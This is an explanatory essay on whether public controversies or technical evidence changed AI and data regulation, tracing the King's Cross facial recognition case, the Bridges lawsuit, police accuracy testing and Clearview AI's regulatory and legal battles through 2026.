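# Deployment controversies that changed AI regulation more than technical evidence did

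## What does it mean for a controversy, and not technical evidence, to change regulation?

A deployment controversy is a public dispute that starts with one identifiable use of a system on real people or outside organisations. Several such disputes over personal data and artificial intelligence (AI) broke out between 2018 and 2020, and after each of them a company, a minister or a regulator changed course. These disputes are the usual support for the strong claim that scandals change technology policy and expert evidence mostly does not. Lupo (2023) generalised the claim in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, calling the history of high-tech regulation "a path studded with incidents" and including cars, aircraft and nuclear power among his examples. The campaign group Digital Citizens Alliance tells a similar story about social media in *When Move Fast and Break Things Breaks People*. The United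 States Congress questioned Facebook's founder over the Cambridge Analytica affair in 2018, after a decade in which lawmakers had done little about reports of harm to children and illegal sales online. This example supports the claim less than it seems to, because the reports that lawmakers had neglected also revealed wrongdoing.

The argument relies mainly on four cases. In August 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that the King's Cross estate in London was using live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of flagged people. In January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that Clearview AI, an American start-up, had copied billions of photographs from websites so that police could search them for a face. In March 2018 British and American newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook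 users. In August 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set A-level grades, the school-leaving results that decide university places.

Technical evidence means measurements, audits, evaluations and expert studies of how a system performs or fails. Risk analysis is a structured estimate, before harm occurs, of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. For a facial recognition camera on a shopping street, a laboratory test of how often it confuses two people is technical evidence. A forecast of how many shoppers it will wrongly flag in a year, and what will happen to them, is risk analysis. If the local paper reveals the camera and people are furious, that is a deployment controversy.

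A controversy is also not quite the same as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions of an incident in use and find that they differ on near misses. The EU's AI Act counts only harm that has happened as a "serious incident", while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports on AI failures, also includes near harm. A controversy requires neither harm nor near harm, since people can object to a camera that has never misidentified anyone.

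In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) takes a fuller definition from Thomas Birkland, which adds that the event is relatively rare, may reveal possible future harm as well as present harm, and harms a definable place or community. In data scandals, often only the news is sudden. Clearview, for example, had been signing up police forces for some time before the public heard of it. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will have any effect. Some help to open a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood coincide. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports from Birkland's later work that many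 do not.

### Five kinds of change

People say that a case "changed regulation" when it led to anything from a cancelled project to an Act of Parliament. Most disagreements about the claim come from this broad usage, so this section separates five outcomes.

The quickest result of a controversy is withdrawal of the system, as happened with the algorithm used for A-level grades. Crowds chanted against it in Whitehall, where the main government offices stand, and the government reversed its position without legislation, according to *More Speed, Less Haste* (2023). A reversal leaves the law unchanged, so another agency could build another model the next year.

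Enforcement of existing law means that a regulator or court holds an organisation to a rule it has already broken, so it is possible only where such a rule exists. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) recounts that when Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its release, no regulation applied, and Microsoft responded with a blog post. In other failures the paper examines, lawmakers could use existing trading or data law.

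When a regulator issues new guidance, it explains to organisations how it interprets the law. In *How do we process biometric data lawfully?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a gym chain that wants to admit members using facial recognition. The gym needs each member's explicit consent and must offer an alternative, such as a PIN, to anyone who declines. Such guidance creates no new offence, and the regulator can rewrite it without asking Parliament.

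When most people hear that a scandal changed regulation, they picture a new binding rule. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef off Alaska in 1989 and spilled 10 million gallons of crude. The Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. It phased in double hulls for tankers and barred some tankers from Prince William Sound, where the spill happened, as the research group AI Impacts notes in *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023).

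The rarest kind of change is a rule that is applied and lasts. In 1972 the American public learned that researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had for decades withheld diagnosis and treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and the review boards that came out of it still vet research on human subjects at institutions with federal funding. DeLeo and colleagues warn, however, that a new statute after a disaster is not evidence that anyone learned from it, since many such statutes only send more money to existing programmes.

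One case can produce several of these outcomes, and they can work against each other. For example, a company may withdraw a system so quickly that lawmakers lose interest.

### Four checks on whether the controversy was the cause

That a rule came after a scandal does not show that the scandal produced it. Four questions help to tell:

1. Timing. Did the rule come after the controversy, and soon enough for a connection to be plausible?
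2. Preparation. Was somebody already writing the rule before the story broke?
3. Content. Does the rule deal with what went wrong?
4. Similar cases. Did the same rule appear in places that had no scandal, and did similar scandals elsewhere lead to nothing?

In an invented example, a newspaper reveals in March that a bus company uses software to score its drivers' alertness from video of their faces, and that it suspended a woman whose eyelid droops after a stroke. The drivers strike and the company drops the software. In September parliament passes an Automated Hiring Act, which commentators call the bus drivers' law. It requires employers to tell job applicants when software has ranked them.

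The controversy got the software withdrawn, but it had little to do with the law now named after it. The story's timing of six months is about right, but the ministry had published the draft the previous November, and parliament passed it almost unchanged. The Act covers hiring and has no clause on cameras or suspensions, so the bus company could lawfully reinstall its software the next day. A neighbouring country with no scandal passed nearly the same Act that year, and another country had its own bus scandal and passed nothing.

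If the draft had instead sat in committee for six years, and ministers had revived it in the week of the strike, the scandal would explain why the Act passed that September, and the civil servants' draft would explain what is in it. "Caused the rule" can refer to either the timing or the content, and the difference matters for judging whether expert work was wasted. The *Exxon Valdez* case looks somewhat like this second version. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the disaster broke a long legislative deadlock, so Congress had been arguing over the matter well before the spill. The content check also points strongly to the spill's influence, given the clause on Prince William Sound.

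Other well-known pairings are weaker examples. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is often credited with stopping American nuclear power, but AI Impacts records that safety rules were already tightening and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants. AI Impacts also lists the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer as a result of the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985. Governments signed the convention in March 1985, two months before the British team published its finding, so it fails the test on timing, although the much stronger Montreal Protocol of 1987 passes.

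On its own, the content check can mislead, because an event may affect a rule about something else. The list also links mad cow disease to Europe's bans on genetically modified crops. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it quite possibly contributed to the bans by reducing public trust in food regulators. American school shootings are the standard warning about similar cases, since each one captures attention but few lead to a change in policy.

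### The scandals that nobody remembers

Even if every case on a list of famous scandals passed all four checks, selection bias would make the list overstate how often scandals change regulation. Scandals that led to a law are commemorated and written up in textbooks, while those that led nowhere are forgotten.

By a generous reading, ten of the twelve entries (83%) on the AI Impacts list ended in some change of policy or practice. If another 188 comparable scandals had no effect and went unrecorded, the true rate would be ten in 200, or 5%. Nobody knows how many such cases there are. King's Cross, Clearview, Cambridge Analytica and the A-level algorithm are famous partly because they had consequences, so counting successes among those four cannot give a rate either.

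The AI Incident Database comes closest to a list that includes controversies that did not change regulation. Richards and colleagues reviewed all 962 incidents in it as of March 2025. Editors had tagged 48 of them, about 5%, as having drawn a response. The tag was meant for official acknowledgements by the organisations responsible, but 97% of the tagged reports described something else, such as reactions from parents, campaigners or legislators. An acknowledgement is also a much lower bar than a regulation. These figures don't measure how often AI scandals change the law, but they suggest that most incidents get no response.

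Even this record overrepresents dramatic incidents. Its entries come from news media, almost all in English, and journalists prefer surprising and controversial stories. Sean McGregor, who started the database, observed in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) that the incidents with the most reports tend to be more damaging or sensational. Harms that build up slowly, or that nobody has yet described, hardly appear.

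The database does allow a comparison of like with like. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system, most of them deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), made up 9.4% of all entries but 29% of those with a response. Incidents in which one organisation had both built and run the system made up 45% of all entries but 33% of those with a response, so a visible harm with an obvious culprit was not enough to ensure a response.

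### Evidence inside a scandal

Controversy and technical evidence can be hard to separate, because a controversy is sometimes how the evidence becomes public. Lupo argues that an accident may be the only thing that reveals how a technology works when a company protects it as a trade secret. Richards and colleagues describe how, after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, official investigators published detailed reports, and Macrae later identified 24 sources of risk from the public record. The distinction is even less clear for the ozone hole, because the alarming event was itself a measurement, and scientists had already predicted the depletion.

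Evidence may also have a poor record of changing regulation partly because of who argued against it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that calls for more proof delayed regulation and protected industry in the tobacco debate around 1965 and the fossil fuel debate around 1985. If that is right, a scandal may work by making it embarrassing to keep asking for more study, even if the existing studies were good.

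Most AI failures, however, have no investigator. Newspaper stories seldom include a system's error rates or design documents, so someone needs the power to demand them. In Britain, the data protection regulator has that power when the system handles personal information.

### What data protection law lets a regulator do

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. The UK GDPR is based on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so regulators across Europe apply similar rules. It sets seven principles and does not single out AI. The ICO's *A guide to the data protection principles* lists the first as lawfulness, fairness and transparency.

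Before using personal information, an organisation must choose one of six lawful bases: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task or legitimate interests. If it uses biometric data to identify people, as facial recognition does, it must also meet one of ten stricter conditions. Explicit consent is often the natural choice, and it suits the gym with its PIN. It rarely suits a street camera, because walking into view is not agreement. The operator then has to show that the processing is necessary and proportionate under another condition, such as preventing crime. The ICO says an operator who cannot meet any condition must not use the system.

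The UK government's *ICO and Redress* lists the ICO's main formal powers, which are to demand information, inspect an organisation's compliance, in some circumstances without notice, order it to take steps to comply, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher. Since June 2026 the ICO has also been able to compel witnesses to attend interviews and call for reports by approved persons, according to its *One year on* (2026), which also announced that work was starting on a statutory code of practice for AI and automated decisions. On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions with the same role and powers, as the government department DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

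A regulator that has these powers may not use them. Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* counts one case of "regulatory action" among the 25,582 complaints the ICO received in 2024. The group wants the regulator reformed, and many of those complaints no doubt deserved no formal action. Still, at that rate, a scandal can reach a regulator with ample powers and lead to no formal action.

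## What did the King's Cross facial recognition story change?

The King's Cross story reached the ICO within days, and the regulator closed the case without announcing a fine or an order. The story's clearest effect was on the site itself, where the owners dropped a new face-scanning system they had been preparing to install. Most of the law on facial recognition that Britain has made or promised since 2019 stems from trials that police forces were running in the same years, and from a Cardiff man's court case against one of those forces.

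The estate covers 67 acres around King's Cross station in London and is owned by a private partnership, but anyone can walk through it. On 12 August 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that cameras there were scanning faces. The developer, Argent, replied that this was one of "a number of detection and tracking methods" it used to "ensure public safety", according to BBC News' *Data regulator probes King's Cross facial recognition tech*. Argent did not say how long it had been scanning faces, on what legal basis, or how it protected the data. Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to ask whether the system was legal and called for new laws, according to ITPro's *Sadiq Khan concerned over facial recognition at King's Cross*. The ICO said it was "deeply concerned" and opened an investigation.

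Robert Evans, who headed the partnership, answered the mayor on 14 August. According to City AM's *King's Cross ditches facial recognition technology after watchdog savaged plans*, he wrote that two cameras on King's Boulevard had scanned faces until 2018 and that the partnership was rolling out an upgraded system to pick out "flagged" people, such as missing persons and past offenders. Less than three weeks later, the partnership announced that it had stopped that work and had "no plans" to bring facial recognition back. Research Live's *Facial recognition tech 'not currently used' at King's Cross* reports that the two cameras ran from May 2016 to March 2018. The newspaper story therefore appeared 17 months after the last scan, and the outcry stopped a future system rather than one in use.

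The story made the police look worse than the developer. British Transport Police told Research Live that it had "not contributed, nor benefited", and the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, also denied involvement. In September the Met admitted that its denial was "incorrect" (BBC News, *Met Police gave images for King's Cross facial recognition scans*). A month later it published the details, which BBC News summarised in *Met police admits it lacks records of King's Cross face matches*. Officers in the borough of Camden had given the estate seven images of people whom police had arrested and then charged, cautioned, reprimanded or formally warned. The Met's headquarters said it had issued the false denial because the borough had made the agreement locally. British Transport Police also turned out to have supplied images.

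The Met had no record of whether the cameras ever matched any of the seven people or whether officers acted on a match. Argent told the campaign group Big Brother Watch that at least two security officers, one of them often a police employee, confirmed each match, and that it kept match data for up to 30 days. The partnership had deleted all the data by the time anyone asked. The case caused a scandal but produced almost no technical evidence, because nobody can calculate how often the cameras were right.

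### How the regulator closed the case

ICO staff demanded information from the organisations involved and inspected the equipment on site. They seem to have finished before the end of the year, because the ICO's disclosure log (2025) lists a request for an "outcome letter" that the ICO sent to King's Cross in 2019. The ICO answered it in June 2025 but withheld part of the information.

The terms of the letter were probably mild. *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021), the ICO's Opinion on operators other than the police, describes six completed investigations without naming the organisations. All six had stopped processing faces and, where relevant, had assured the ICO that they had deleted the biometric data. The ICO gave them advice and closed the cases with "no further action". King's Cross is very likely one of the six. Some of the six cases fell under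 the Data Protection Act 1998, and the King's Cross cameras were switched off two months before a stricter law replaced that Act in May 2018. The 1998 Act capped fines at £500,000 and gave biometric data no special protection, so the ICO had weaker powers over those two cameras than it would have today.

The Opinion is the most substantial result that can plausibly be traced to King's Cross. The ICO drew on 14 examples of planned or actual systems, 11 of them for surveillance, and estimated that they had processed the faces of potentially millions of people. Few operators could explain why they needed to scan everyone who walked past. Some repeated their supplier's accuracy figures without knowing their source. The ICO concluded that indiscriminate scanning in public places must clear "a high bar" to be lawful, and it set out how an operator should show that a system is necessary and proportionate.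 It also said that its role was not to ban a technology.

Companies kept installing cameras under that bar. The ICO investigated Facewatch, which sells face-matching to shops, and decided in March 2023 that the company's improvements made further action unnecessary. Facewatch then advertised that the regulator had found it "fully compliant", and the ICO had to write again to ask it to stop.

### The police trials and the Bridges case

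The Met ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, and South Wales Police began using it in 2017. That December Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, passed a police camera van while shopping in Cardiff. He came across another the following March at a protest outside an arms fair. With support from the campaign group Liberty, he sued the force, arguing that it had breached his right to privacy, data protection law and anti-discrimination law (ICO, 2019).

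The High Court dismissed the claim on 4 September 2019, two days after the King's Cross partnership gave up its plans. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on three points. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to park the van, so the intrusion on privacy was not "in accordance with the law". The force's data protection impact assessment, a legally required analysis of risks, was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the intrusion was lawful. The force had also failed in its duty to consider equality, because it had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities.

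The judges did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret, and an expert witness for Bridges explained that nobody could rule out bias without that data. The court held that commercial secrecy did not excuse the force from checking, so its failure to obtain technical evidence was a breach of the law. No newspaper story about King's Cross could have established that. The judges also rejected Bridges's argument that scanning him on those two occasions was disproportionate, and they left the force free to resume once it had fixed its policies.

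In October 2019 the ICO (2019) published an Opinion, primarily for police forces, that called for a statutory code of practice on live facial recognition. According to SCL's *Facial Recognition*, the Opinion concluded a 17-month investigation that concentrated on police use. The work therefore began more than a year before the *Financial Times* story about King's Cross, although the Opinion appeared eleven weeks after it.

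The government's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice has a similar history. Tony Porter, then the surveillance camera commissioner, told the BBC that King's Cross showed why ministers needed to update the code, since no standards governed who went on a private operator's watchlist or how good the equipment was. But the government had already promised an update, and Porter was complaining about the delay in his annual report. The revised code, which took effect in January 2022, reflected the Bridges judgment. It bound police forces and local authorities but was voluntary for private operators, and it left Porter's questions about private watchlists unanswered.

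### What the tests of accuracy found

Six weeks before the King's Cross story, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published an independent study of the Met's trials. They had watched six of the ten trials, both in the control rooms and on the street. The system produced 42 matches that they could assess. Officers in the control room rejected 16 as not credible and sent colleagues after the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22, and 14 of them were the wrong person. The researchers could confirm eight matches as correct, or 19% of the 42.

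The Met objected to the study's tone and preferred another measure, by which the system made a mistake on one face in a thousand. Both figures can be true because they divide by different totals. Suppose a van scans 10,000 passers-by and raises 12 alerts, 10 of them wrong. The system has wrongly flagged 0.1% of the people scanned, and 83% of its alerts are false. The first percentage is reassuring to a passer-by, who will almost certainly not be stopped. The second matters more to an officer deciding whether to stop somebody, and to the person stopped.

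Fussey and Murray also warned that a court might well find the trials unlawful. The Bridges appeal proved them largely right about the legal weaknesses, though the case was against a different force. The Met had already paused its use of the cameras earlier in 2019, and the mayor's office wanted no further deployments until the force had met the conditions of the London Policing Ethics Panel, an advisory body. Despite the study, the Met announced in January 2020 that it would start using the cameras operationally.

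Testing had more influence once officials commissioned it. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the live facial recognition system that the Met and South Wales Police were using. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups when the match threshold, the similarity score needed to raise an alert, was 0.6 or higher. The Met set its threshold above that level.

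The laboratory's results for another police system, published in December 2025, were much worse. Officers use this retrospective system to search the custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from, say, a shop's security footage. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

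Police chiefs had known about the problem for over a year. The *Guardian* reported that they had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then lowered it the next month after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Technical evidence changed police practice for about a month, and the newspaper then turned the evidence into a controversy.

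Evidence can also stop a deployment without much publicity. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to Biometric Update's news page *Information Commissioner's Office (ICO)*. In August 2026, the ICO was still pressing police forces to follow its data management recommendations (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*).

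### The law the government has promised

The Home Office opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) on 4 December 2025, the same week as the bias results. It ran until 12 February 2026 and proposed rules for law enforcement only, so a landlord running cameras like those at King's Cross would have stayed under general data protection law.

Several people objected to that limit. William Page of Birmingham Law School argued in *Two Cameras, Two Rules* that the new law should hold police and shops to the same standards, since both scan people in public places. The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) asked the Home Office to include private operators who use the technology for law enforcement in places such as shops, parks and leisure centres. The ICO supported a clearer framework but insisted, in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal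 framework* (2026), that data protection law must remain central.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would create a statutory framework for the police and other public bodies, with a new independent oversight body (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the main duties. Police may use the technology only where officers believe wanted people could be present, and someone independent must test every system for bias by age, gender and race. If a force does not comply, the oversight body can ask a court for an injunction. The Home Office also promised "a separate legal code for the private sector", aimed at businesses that use facial recognition to tackle crime.

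None of this is law yet, but ministers plan to legislate through a Police Reform Bill covering England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). On 17 November William Webster, who now oversees police use of biometrics and cameras, was still waiting for the bill to be introduced in Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan and listed unresolved questions, including how officials will measure necessity and proportionality and whether the oversight body will have enough money.

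Meanwhile the number of cameras keeps growing. The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans, and credits a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests in six months. Ministers therefore want a new law because they regard the present one as a patchwork and want the public to accept a technology they intend to use more, and their case has little to do with scandal.

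### How much of this came from King's Cross?

The cancelled system is the part of the King's Cross case that passes the four checks most easily. The partnership was still planning to install it on 14 August 2019 and had dropped it by 2 September. Only the mayor's questions, the ICO's investigation and the press coverage came in between to explain the change. But even here, a similar case in Manchester weakens the claim that a scandal was necessary. The surveillance camera commissioner had already blocked an arrangement there between the police and a shopping centre, with far less publicity. A watchdog who learned of a scheme early enough could get the same result.

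It is harder to judge how much the story influenced the ICO's 2021 Opinion. The Opinion deals with the same kind of conduct, in which private operators scan everyone on their premises and tell them little about it. In the week after the *Financial Times* story, Big Brother Watch publicised similar schemes at the Meadowhall shopping centre in Sheffield, a museum in Liverpool and a conference centre in Birmingham. The ICO later said it had examined shops, museums and conference centres, among other settings. Biometric Update's *Can businesses be trusted* reported at the time that King's Cross was also central to an inquiry by a Home Office advisory panel. That inquiry led to the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group's *Briefing note on the ethical issues arising from public–private collaboration* (2021). However, nine of the ICO's 14 examples reached it as impact assessments from industry.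 Companies would have kept sending those in without any scandal, and the regulator would probably have had to publish its view eventually. The story most likely brought the guidance forward and gave it better examples.

The King's Cross story explains very little about how the rules on police use developed. The ICO's investigation of the police and the Bridges lawsuit both began in 2018, before the story broke. The Court of Appeal's complaints about watchlists and discretion, and its demand that someone check for bias, reappear in the 2026 proposals. Official test results in December 2025 made that demand hard to refuse, although the Home Office's *Options assessment* had already listed preventing bias among the subjects of the consultation. Bridges was also a deployment controversy, since it began when a camera scanned a particular man on a particular street, and it changed the law because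 a court could examine what the police force had failed to measure.

The comparison with Europe also counts against King's Cross as a cause. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places and leaves private operators under more general rules. Britain's consultation a year later made nearly the same distinction. Legislators in both places treated the state's use of facial recognition as the more urgent problem, but the King's Cross scandal was about a private company's cameras.

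The planned code for businesses is the one binding rule that would deal with what happened at King's Cross, and it comes seven years late. When the Home Office announced the code, it mentioned shops, which have adopted the technology widely since 2019, but not the estate. On 30 November 2026 the *Daily Mail* reported that Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, would use facial recognition in more than 3,000 stores, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026). Tesco's system searches recorded footage and does not scan shoppers live, so the ICO's 2021 Opinion does not cover it, although data protection law still applies. The King's Cross partnership said it ran its cameras to help the police prevent crime, so the new code ought to cover a similar scheme. Webster also asks how anyone will enforce the code against a business.

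## What did the exposure of Clearview AI change?

Privacy regulators in North America, Europe and Australia found that Clearview AI had broken the law, and five of them fined it. The company left Canada and gave up nearly all its private customers in the United States, and the European Union banned the method it used to build its database. Clearview still sells face searches to American police, from a collection about twenty times as large as when the story broke. There is no public sign that it has paid any of the fines.

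The system at King's Cross could only tell a guard whether a passer-by was on a short list, whereas a Clearview customer can often identify a stranger from a photograph. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) describes how the software works. It copies pictures of faces from public web pages and keeps each page's title and web address. A neural network turns each face into a list of 512 numbers, called a vector, and pictures of the same person produce similar vectors. When a customer uploads a picture, the system compares its vector with all the stored ones and returns the closest matches, with links to the pages they came from. Clearview told the investigators that it held no names or addresses, but the linked pages often include them.

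### The story, and a warning nine years earlier

Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had shown in 2011 that this kind of search was possible. They photographed student volunteers on campus, compared the pictures with Facebook profile photos using off-the-shelf software, and identified about a third of the students. The next year the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, recommended that companies get people's express consent before identifying them to someone who did not know them. The recommendation was not binding, and Clearview built its business on identifying people to strangers without their consent.

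On 18 January 2020 Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using Clearview in the past year, and that the company had collected over three billion images. Hill had asked police officers to run her photograph through the system, and some got calls from the company asking whether they were talking to the media. In February *BuzzFeed News* obtained a leaked customer list, which covered more than two dozen countries and included retailers as well as police forces.

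Within a week of Hill's article, New Jersey's attorney general told the state's police to stop using the service. Twitter, Google and Facebook demanded that Clearview stop copying pictures from their sites. Its founder, Hoan Ton-That, replied that the company had a constitutional right to collect public information.

### Leaving a country without deleting its faces

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta opened investigations in February 2020, citing the press coverage as the reason in their joint report. They found that Canadian organisations had opened 48 accounts, most of them free trials, and run thousands of searches. Only the national police, the RCMP, had paid. Clearview suspended its other Canadian users in March and left the Canadian market in July.

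The withdrawal applied only to customers. The company has since continued to collect images of faces from around the world, including those of people in British Columbia, according to the province's Court of Appeal in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026).

Regulators could punish Clearview's customers more easily than the company, because the customers were public bodies in the regulators' own countries. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in February 2021 for using Clearview, and that June Canada's federal commissioner found that the RCMP had broken privacy law.

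### What the regulators decided

| Country | Decision | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Unlawful, February 2021; three provinces then ordered deletion | None | Clearview challenged all three orders |
| Australia | Order to stop and delete, October 2021 | None | Clearview dropped its appeal in 2023 |
| Italy | Unlawful, early 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| UK | Unlawful, May 2022 | £7.5 million | Still before the courts |
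| Greece | Unlawful, July 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France | Unlawful, October 2022 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the order | No known payment |
| Netherlands | Unlawful, September 2024 | €30.5 million | No known payment |

Clearview's main defence in Canada was that the pictures were already public. The commissioners answered that people who post a photograph do not expect a company to use it to identify them, and that the legal exception for "publicly available" information does not cover a use unrelated to the original one. They also held that consent could not have made the practice lawful, because a reasonable person would not accept the mass identification of people never suspected of anything as a purpose.

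Technical evidence played almost no part in these rulings. The Canadian report mentions credible doubts about the reliability of Clearview's own tests, but the commissioners did not rule on them. In 2021 the algorithm scored among the best in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This made no difference to the regulators who ruled afterwards, because even an error-free search would have used the pictures without permission.

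The fines in the four EU countries add up to €95.7 million. Clearview has no office in Europe where they could be enforced, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's fines. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". The Dutch regulator said it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, and in October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria with the same aim. In *60 miliard tváří*, an article for the Czech site Lupa.cz, Vlačihová treats the case as a test of Europe's ability to enforce its data protection law, and judges that Europe is doing badly.

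Australia won its legal case against Clearview but then stopped pursuing the company. A tribunal ruled in May 2023 that the country's Privacy Act applied to Clearview, and the company withdrew its appeal that August, which left the deletion order in force, according to documents the regulator, the OAIC, later released. InnovationAus' *OAIC won't pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach* reports that questions about compliance arose when Ton-That said it was impossible to tell whether any of the company's images showed an Australian. In August 2024 the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, decided that further action was not warranted. Michael West Media, an Australian news site, noted that there was no evidence Clearview had ever obeyed the order.

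### The law that came from a bankruptcy

Clearview made its largest concessions in Illinois, under the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which the state passed twelve years before the scandal. A company called Pay By Touch had let shoppers pay at supermarket tills with a fingerprint linked to their bank account. When it went bankrupt in late 2007, its customers faced the possibility that creditors would sell their fingerprints. Illinois legislators introduced the bill two months later. Kathy Ryg, who presented it in the state's House of Representatives, told members that the bankruptcy had left thousands of shoppers wondering what would happen to their data. The governor signed the bill in October 2008.

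The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand or eye. A company must tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, and get their written agreement. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and may not sell the data. The ban on sales closely matches the worry about Pay By Touch, and the timing fits, so the bankruptcy easily passes two of the four checks. But the bankruptcy was hardly a scandal, and few people outside the state noticed it.

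Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue a company that violates their rights for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that they can sue without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. Texas and Washington have similar laws, but only their attorneys general can enforce them. Clearview copied billions of faces, and if only a million Illinois residents each won $1,000, it would owe $1 billion, more than four times its 2024 value.

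The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several Illinois groups, including organisations for survivors of domestic and sexual violence, sued Clearview in May 2020. The company argued that free speech protected its searches, failed to get the case dismissed, and settled in May 2022. It agreed to permanently stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States, and to stop serving all public bodies in Illinois, including the police, until May 2027. It also agreed to end free trials for officers whose employers did not know about them, and to let Illinois residents block searches for their faces.

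A separate nationwide class action ended in a settlement that gives the victims a 23% share in Clearview, because the company could not afford a large payout. The share was worth about $52 million at Clearview's valuation the year before a federal judge approved the deal in March 2025. The victims collect if Clearview is sold or lists on the stock market, or they can choose to take 17% of its revenue over a fixed period. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected, partly because the deal did nothing to stop the company's conduct.

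The Illinois litigation also mattered in Canada, even before the 2022 settlement. By late 2021 Clearview had agreed to take steps to stop collecting the faces of Illinois residents and to block searches of those it already held. When British Columbia's commissioner asked about this, the company said, without explaining why, that it could not take similar steps for people in the province. The commissioner issued his order that December, and the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld it in February 2026. In April Clearview applied to take the case to the Supreme Court of Canada, whose file showed no decision in early June (*Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia*, 2026). Clearview's challenge in Quebec was also undecided that spring (Davidson and Ariganello, *Scraping The Surface*, 2026).

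### Does British law reach a company in New York?

According to Daily Research News Online's *ICO Appeal Overturns Clearview GDPR Decision* (2025), the ICO proposed in 2021 to fine Clearview just over £17 million. In May 2022 it fined the company £7.5 million instead and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. The courts have since been considering whether the ICO had the authority to do so.

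In a hypothetical case, a woman in Leeds posts a holiday photograph, Clearview copies it in the United States, and a detective in Tennessee later finds it while searching for a suspect. The UK GDPR covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. It excludes some state activities, such as protecting national security.

The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, sided with Clearview in October 2023. It held that Clearview's clients monitor people's behaviour and that Clearview's work relates to that monitoring, so the company falls within the law's geographical reach. But the clients work for foreign governments, whose activities fall outside the law's subject matter, and the tribunal concluded that Clearview's work therefore did too. Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI*, a law firm's commentary, singled out the first half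 of the ruling as the interesting part because it read "relating to" broadly, in the ICO's favour.

The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reversed the result on 6 October 2025. Its three judges held that the exclusion protects activities that states have reserved to themselves, and that a private company cannot claim it through its customers. They also decided that Clearview itself monitors people, since collecting and sorting data with software for later use can count as monitoring even if no human watches. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) describes how the judges compared this to CCTV, which monitors from the moment it starts recording, whether or not anyone looks at the tape. The judges noted that the stored pictures reveal a lot about behaviour, such as drinking, smoking or watching sport.

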